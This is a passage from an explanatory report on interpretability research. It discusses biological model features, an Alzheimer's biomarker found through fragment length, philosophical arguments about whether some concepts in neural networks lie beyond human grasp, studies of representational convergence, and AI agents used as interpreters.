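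They had more success controlling the model with an ordered autoencoder, whose training pushes the first entries in the dictionary to capture the most general patterns. The more they strengthened one of these entries, the more IGHJ4 antibodies the model generated, while strengthening another reduced the number. Both entries were active across much of the sequence, with no obvious pattern. The features that were easiest to recognise were therefore the least useful for control. A biologist who saw only the first set of features could learn to spot IGHJ4 but would wrongly predict the effects of interventions.

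Some features in Simon and Zou's model were recognizable, and someone who knew what they responded to could have predicted the effect of changing them. In collagen, the amino acid glycine occurs at every third position, and some features respond to this repeat. When the researchers strengthened these features at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three places later. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers changed them.

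### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's January 2026 report, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, started with a model's features and ended with a test on people. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease. Goodfire studied Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente. Pleiades learned from human DNA sequences and methylation, the small chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes a cell uses.

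Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's from these fragments, with data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Goodfire first found with probes that Pleiades encodes both the methylation and length of each fragment. It then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all of them closely tracked fragment length.

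This was a surprise, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length. A biological connection is plausible, though. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, with 147 letters on each spool, or about 167 including the linking stretch. Fragment lengths therefore carry information about how DNA was packed and how the cell died. In Pleiades, the lengths lie along a U-shaped curve, and Goodfire reports that it bends at these two values. The evidence for this is less clear, because one passage describes the bend at 167 as a minimum and another as a peak.

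Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier that does not use Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of fragments shorter than 147 letters, in each of 354 regions of the genome. From the resulting 2,478 candidates, it kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in repeated resampling of the original group. It tested the result on 25 people from a second study, alongside classifiers based on methylation and on which types of cell the DNA came from. The scores below are the probability that a randomly chosen patient ranks above a randomly chosen person without the disease, so 0.5 is chance:

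| Information used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The combined classifier scored only 0.51 on a group with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

The result is promising but uncertain because, with only 25 people, the intervals overlap widely and the advantage of fragment length could be much smaller than it looks. Goodfire also warns that length might reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease. For instance, the fragments might differ because one clinic stored patients' blood differently. Testing a second group makes this less likely, as does comparing regions within each person instead of using absolute lengths. Goodfire and its partner did both the analysis and the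 test, so a larger independent study would be especially valuable. Goodfire says validation in larger groups is underway.

Fragment length is a familiar concept, and cancer researchers already use it to detect tumours, but people lacked a reason to try it for Alzheimer's. Goodfire therefore presents interpretability as a way to choose which hypotheses to test first. This use of interpretability is valuable but does not require anyone to learn a new concept.

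### The Actually Smart Hans Problem

The philosopher Florian Boge describes a harder case in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really responding to unintended cues from its trainer. Researchers use the horse's name for neural networks that succeed through accidental patterns in their data and fail where those patterns don't hold. Boge asks what would happen if the horse really could do arithmetic, by a method nobody understood.

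The problem arises when a network relies on features that are hard or impossible for people to recognise, occur throughout a large and complex dataset, and are very useful for scientific prediction. Scientists would then lack the concepts to explain why the network succeeds or to build their own theory. Boge thinks the non-robust features of image classifiers suggest that this could happen. He doubts that current networks have concepts in the full sense, but thinks they have "functional concept proxies", parts that function as concepts within a particular task. This makes the problem worse, because scientists could not learn real concepts from a network that has none.

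Boge's example of a network called SciNet shows why interpretation may not be enough. Researchers trained it to predict the motion of a pendulum, and two of its internal units came to track the two constants in the physicists' equation. The researchers could recognize the constants because they already knew which quantities to plot the units against. If the units had tracked an undiscovered quantity, the researchers could have plotted their values but not explained them.

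A particle physics study that Boge also discusses suggests how researchers might at least detect the problem. Spencer Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that produced a new particle. They then adjusted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished these collisions from others. In one simulation, this reduced the network to guessing. In another, the network still did better than chance until they also removed information about the angles at which other particles flew apart. If a network kept succeeding after researchers had removed every quantity they could think of, it would probably be using one they had not thought of, though the method would not identify it.

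None of the biological results so far is a clear case of Boge's problem. Fragment length was easy to recognise once somebody looked, and the unmatched protein features may turn out to have familiar descriptions. Boge accepts that interpretability can help but thinks it probably won't be enough if a network's success depends on many new concepts at once.

### Explaining the model or the world

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, July 2026) raises a more basic objection, that interpretability research explains "the *model*, not the *world*". A model can predict well without representing what causes the things it predicts. The paper's clearest example comes from Vafa and colleagues, who trained models that predicted the paths of planets accurately but had not learned Newton's laws, so even a perfect explanation of those models would explain gravity poorly.

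Posner and colleagues cite a study of models trained on gene activity in single cells. It found that the models' internal connections reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. Another study found that such models were no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a cell's genes. Posner and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot simply extract explanations after training, and should instead design models that must learn reusable mechanisms.

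They are right that a feature is not in itself evidence about biology, but it can suggest a claim that researchers can test without the model, as Goodfire did with fragment length. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also uses protein features to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms. If such a hypothesis fails, researchers may have misinterpreted the model, or the model may be wrong about biology. A successful test teaches them something about the world even if the rest of the model relies on shortcuts.

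Laboratory data can provide this link on a larger scale. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examines mutations that replace one amino acid with another. A mutation can silence a feature at some positions, making it less active there than in the normal protein. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a feature for something like a binding site, the more the protein's function suffered in laboratory tests. The researchers did not use those test results to train the features. This correlation does not prove that the features represent causes, but it connects the model's activations to measurements of real proteins.

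### Trusting a feature without understanding it

The features in that study already had names, but researchers could apply the same test to one without a name. If mutations that silence an unnamed feature nearly always damaged the protein, biologists would have good reason to think that the feature marks something real, and could use it to predict which mutations are harmful. This would partly answer Cameron Buckner's worry that a predictive pattern might be an artefact, like lens flare in a photograph. But if biologists still had to run the model to find where the feature was active in a new protein, they would be using a reliable instrument without understanding what it measures.

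People could close that gap without finding a familiar name for the feature. After studying many examples with feedback, biologists might learn to mark the amino acids that activate it in proteins they had never seen. If they could also predict which mutations would stop the feature from activating and what the protein would then fail to do, they would have the kind of skill that de Regt requires for understanding, and laboratory results would provide evidence of that skill.

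By this standard, researchers understand what Pleiades's nine features respond to much better than they understand why fragment length should indicate Alzheimer's. They can measure a fragment and predict roughly how the features will respond. A larger study could confirm that the lengths differ in patients, and doctors might then reasonably rely on the test. But to understand the connection with the disease, researchers would need to know which cells release the unusual fragments and what cuts them short. They could then predict, for example, whether the lengths should change before symptoms appear, or return to normal if a treatment kept those cells alive.

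## Whether some concepts lie beyond human grasp

Biologists may one day learn to recognise the protein features that match nothing in their databases. If they fail, they may only have lacked a good explanation, or the feature may be one that no explanation could make clear to a person. No experiment has shown that such features exist, so much of the debate is about whether they could.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

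In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the set of concepts a machine can understand (*C*ₘ) with the set its human interpreter can understand (*C*ₕ). If *C*ₘ lies inside *C*ₕ, the interpreter already has every concept the machine uses; otherwise, the machine has some that the interpreter lacks. In Othello-GPT, "Mine at D4" was in both sets from the start, while the rule about A4 was only in the machine's set until somebody wrote it down. Alien concepts, which people could not understand even with help, threaten interpretability only if the model relies on them for something important.

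Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that the concepts important to an intelligence's behaviour rarely or never lie beyond human grasp. Their Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The Weak Principle makes this claim only for most of the important behaviour. Both principles allow people plenty of time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools.

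They acknowledge that they give no arguments for the principle, and they ask other researchers to make it precise and then prove or refute it. They argue that interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak version is true, but that is no reason to believe this version.

The word "most" also needs a measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained, but this would be a risky choice because in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a component that explained very little of the variance largely determined the model's answers in some tasks. People could understand nine-tenths of a model's activity by this measure and still miss what determined its answer.

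### What universal computation does not guarantee

Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow the physicist David Deutsch in comparing their principle to a result about computers. A universal computer can simulate any other computer, given enough time and memory. People may be universal in a similar way, able to understand anything another intelligence of the same class can explain.

People can in principle simulate a network, because each step is simple arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B needs roughly eight billion multiplications to produce one token, so someone doing one per second without a break would take about 250 years. They would then know the token but not why the model produced it.

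Universality in computing also ignores limits on time and memory, which are the main reasons to doubt that people can understand every model. And nobody has defined an explanatory complexity class. If the class contains only intelligences that people can understand, the principle is true by definition. If it includes every possible computer program, the analogy gives no reason to believe the principle.

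Generalisation is a better reason for optimism. A network that does well on new data has usually found regularities, which make a shorter description possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression for this reason. But a zip file, they point out, is no easier to understand than the original, so a short description helps people only if they can reason with it.

### Too many parts, or too much at once

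Limits on human memory and attention cause two different problems. An explanation may have too many parts for anyone to read, or a single part may require people to consider too many things at once.

The proof of the four-colour theorem is hard to follow because it has so many parts, but it contains no concept that mathematicians cannot grasp. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A mathematician can learn what an arrangement is and how the check works, but the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody could survey the whole proof.

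In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reports that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought researchers could turn a neural network into code that people could understand. Olah thought the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The kernel has tens of millions of lines, so different programmers understand different parts and rely on short descriptions of the rest. People may be able to understand explanations of neural networks in the same way.

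Dividing the work of understanding a feature among several people doesn't help when all its parts have to be considered together. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on several others. Accuracy fell sharply when the number of interacting factors rose from three to four, and with five it was no better than chance. If a feature depended on ten quantities in this way, and no smaller group of them meant anything separately, a hundred people would be no better able to understand it than one.

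People can raise this limit through training, by learning to treat a combination as a single thing. A physicist thinking about momentum doesn't need to keep mass and velocity in mind separately. Researchers could likewise use rotations to reason about Haiku's counting curve, although nobody can picture the curve itself. The limit is an obstacle, but it doesn't show that any particular feature is beyond human grasp.

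An explanation can also seem too long because people lack a concept that would shorten it. Discrete logarithms, for example, made a short description of the multiplying network possible.

### Minds that are closed to some ideas

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that every kind of mind has limits. A mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys can understand things that rats cannot, and people can understand things that monkeys cannot, so there are probably things that some other kind of mind could understand and people cannot.

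McGinn thought people could not grasp whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People have access to consciousness only through introspection and to the brain only through observation, and McGinn argued that no inference from either could identify the property that links them. That argument doesn't apply to neural networks, where researchers can measure and change every number. The comparison with other animals is more relevant.

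Daniel Dennett replied that a monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, whereas people understand the question McGinn says they can't answer. People can likewise ask what any feature responds to, and they have writing, mathematics and computers to help them find out. These are good reasons to think human limits differ from a monkey's, but people's ability to ask a question doesn't guarantee that they could understand the answer.

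### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of wholly alien concepts makes sense. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) treats a set of concepts as something expressed in a language, so a wholly alien set would require a language that nobody could translate into ours. For that language to count as another way of describing the world, its sentences would have to fit the evidence, which for Davidson means being largely true.

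We explain what makes a foreign sentence true by translating it. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson argues that if we could not translate a speaker's sounds at all, we would have no grounds for calling them true sentences, or even a language.

Davidson allows for smaller differences, but thinks people can identify them only against a background of agreement. An interpreter has to assume that speakers are right about most ordinary things, because otherwise the interpreter couldn't tell an unusual belief from a wrong translation.

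The argument is weaker for neural networks, because researchers can measure a network's success without translating anything. Ilyas and colleagues used such measurements to show that non-robust features are useful. Davidson could answer that translation fails only partially for these features, since researchers knew that they helped to tell cats from dogs.

Thomas Nagel raises a more general objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines a world in which everybody permanently has the mental abilities of a nine-year-old. General relativity would be beyond all of them, and a philosopher among them who used Davidson's argument to deny this would be wrong. The example seems decisive against any attempt to rule out alien concepts just by analysing what we can make sense of, but it doesn't show that such concepts exist in neural networks.

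### Kuhn on learning without translating

Thomas Kuhn claimed that some older scientific theories cannot be translated into modern terms. Davidson and others objected that Kuhn then explained those theories in modern English. Kuhn replied in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) that his critics had confused translating a language with learning it.

Kuhn's main example is the chemistry of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials gave off. Modern chemists can say what some uses of the word referred to, such as "dephlogisticated air", which often referred to oxygen. But no modern phrase can replace "phlogiston" everywhere, because its meaning depends on other terms, such as "principle" and "element", that those chemists also used differently. A historian learns these terms together, much as a child learns a first language, and can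 then follow the old arguments, predict what a phlogiston chemist would have said and teach the terms to others.

The familiarity view requires people to translate a feature, while the fluency view also lets them learn it as a historian learns "phlogiston", by practising until they can use it correctly. If Kuhn is right, a failed translation shows only that a feature is unfamiliar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts both as incomprehensible to people and as "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. This blurs the difference between translating a concept and learning it, because people can learn "phlogiston" even though it is untranslatable in Kuhn's sense.

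A historian has the advantage of sharing the same senses and many of the same interests with the people who wrote the old texts. Someone learning a network's feature lacks this common ground, but can test a guess on as many new inputs as necessary and see the feature's response within seconds. Kuhn's argument doesn't show that people can learn every concept this way, but it does mean that critics need evidence that attempts to teach a concept have failed, which is much harder to collect than evidence that attempts to translate it have failed.

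### Clearer at first, then stranger

Hubinger also reports Olah's prediction about how features change as models improve. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. Stronger models have clearer concepts. Olah's example was InceptionV1, which is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Olah expected this improvement to continue until models reached about human level, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien".

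Commenting on the post, Olah called Hubinger's account "pretty accurate" and suggested that in the last stage, stronger models might have abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can internalise them but take more and more effort to understand. In this report's terms, Olah was predicting increasingly unfamiliar features, not necessarily alien ones.

Another commenter, Daniel Filan, thought the evidence from image classifiers was weak because researchers didn't know how the networks built their apparently human concepts. Filan added that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find, just as neuroscientists struggle to locate ordinary human concepts in the brain.

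The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that AGI is more likely to learn alien concepts in some subjects than in others. There may be no better way to recognise dogs than by roughly the features people use, so a stronger model may use them too. In physics and mathematics, people have often replaced their own concepts with better ones, and a stronger model might develop further improvements. The essay compares us to people in the year 500 who meet a modern physicist carrying electronic devices. The comparison suggests that learning a model's concepts could take us a long time, but some of those people could presumably have learned physics from a patient teacher.

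Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people understand the features of modern vision models. They compared two models trained on labelled photographs with four foundation models, which learn from much broader data and serve many purposes. People saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions marked, and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. They also described features in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered 377 people:

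| Model | Training | Locating the feature (chance = 50) | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labelled photographs. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its features least accurately. This is another reason to doubt that people understand a feature just because they feel they do.

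Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. Their results also fit a simpler explanation. The models with the lowest scores had features that were active over large areas of an image, which made them hard to point to. Each session lasted only 10 to 13 minutes, so the study measured whether people could recognise features almost at once, whereas Olah's prediction is about what they could learn with effort.

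The study is also too small to show how interpretability changes with capability. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two and describe them as largely independent. But they tested only six models, and every estimated correlation was negative for image classification and for dividing images into regions, from −0.48 to −0.77. A larger study might find that more capable models are harder to interpret.

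Developers may be able to influence this trend. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that in language models built with a special module for human-understandable concepts, measures of interpretability improved with more computing power for training. This is encouraging for designers, but it provides little evidence about the features that ordinary models develop.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared language models with people's ratings of word meanings. Larger models generally matched people better, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive).

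### Whether models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. If very different models do arrive at the same representations, the structure of the world might be responsible, and people might have arrived at similar ones too.

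Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they found the ten others that an image model represented most similarly, then counted how many of those images' captions were also among the ten closest to the original image's caption in a language model. The overlap was larger for better language models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more data. For one pair of models, the overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 examples to 0.8% with 15 million. With more neighbours to choose from, an image model might match a photograph of a car to photographs of cars from the same angle, while a language model matched its caption to captions about the same make of car. The overlap was still far above chance, and it stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the data. Koepke and colleagues conclude that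 the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike by chance, because their activations contain more numbers and because researchers who report the best match between any two layers have more layers to choose from. After they corrected for this by randomly re-pairing the inputs, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared, but models still agreed about which items were close neighbours.

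These studies may conflict less than they seem to. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the studies used tests of different strictness. The ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer together than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so the larger test demands finer agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues also found that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove a trend, and that the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead. It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging overall.

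Agreement may also depend on the subject. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that language models' similarity to image models is related to their performance on tests of general knowledge, but not significantly to their performance on mathematical problems. This fits the suggestion that models are more likely to develop strange concepts in mathematics than for everyday objects, but the support is weak because photographs contain little mathematics for an image model to learn.

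Even if models converged strongly on the same features, that would not show that people can understand them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not by itself establish what models represent. Models can also agree with one another and differ from people, as image classifiers do when they share non-robust features.

### When an AI system does the interpreting

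If features become harder to understand, researchers may leave more interpretability work to AI systems. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that propose explanations of a model's behaviour, run experiments and check the results. People choose the topic and the criteria for success, and can intervene along the way.

In one case, Mechanist studied how language models separate facts from people's beliefs. A model told that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles should answer "Los Angeles" when asked what James thinks, but "New Jersey" when asked where the final is. In the small model Pythia-1B, Mechanist found one attention head that was important for reporting such beliefs. Disabling it reduced accuracy on questions about what someone believes from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the fact stayed at 71%. Disabling three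 other heads reduced accuracy on the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief to 100%.

Anyone who reads this explanation can predict which answers will get worse when a given head is disabled, so people can understand the result even though an AI system found it. This case is easy because facts and beliefs are familiar concepts. Mechanist also bases its hypotheses on 13,000 existing studies, which may steer it towards concepts that researchers already use.

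It is harder to say who has understanding when an AI interpreter can use a feature to predict and control a model but cannot teach the feature to anyone. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), the philosopher Michael Stuart argues that people have pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it reliably for their purposes and deserve credit for developing those skills. Stuart argues that current AI systems cannot have it because they are not responsible for their abilities, but that a laboratory can have it by combining its members' skills with an AI system's abilities. For example, Stuart holds that any laboratory using AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding.

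Stuart acknowledges that the responsibility condition is controversial. Without it, an AI interpreter with the right skills might itself count as understanding the model. But the people working with it wouldn't necessarily understand the model too. Stuart says that scientists who learn to use an AI tool mainly come to understand the tool, and only indirectly what they use it to study. People who use an AI interpreter might know which questions it answers reliably and how to act on its answers, and still have no idea why the model behaves as it does.

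That would not meet de Regt's standard, because people who rely on the interpreter for every prediction are only reading its answers. Researchers could test for this by asking people to predict, without the interpreter, what the model will do in a new case.

AI interpreters could also provide better evidence about whether alien concepts exist. A system that had mastered an unfamiliar feature could try to teach it to many people and other AI systems, and give them all feedback on new examples. The AlphaZero researchers did something similar on a small scale when they kept only concepts that another network could learn and then showed them to grandmasters. If the other systems learned a feature quickly, while people still failed after years of different lessons and with every aid anyone could devise, we could reasonably conclude that the feature was probably beyond human grasp, though a better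 teacher might still succeed.
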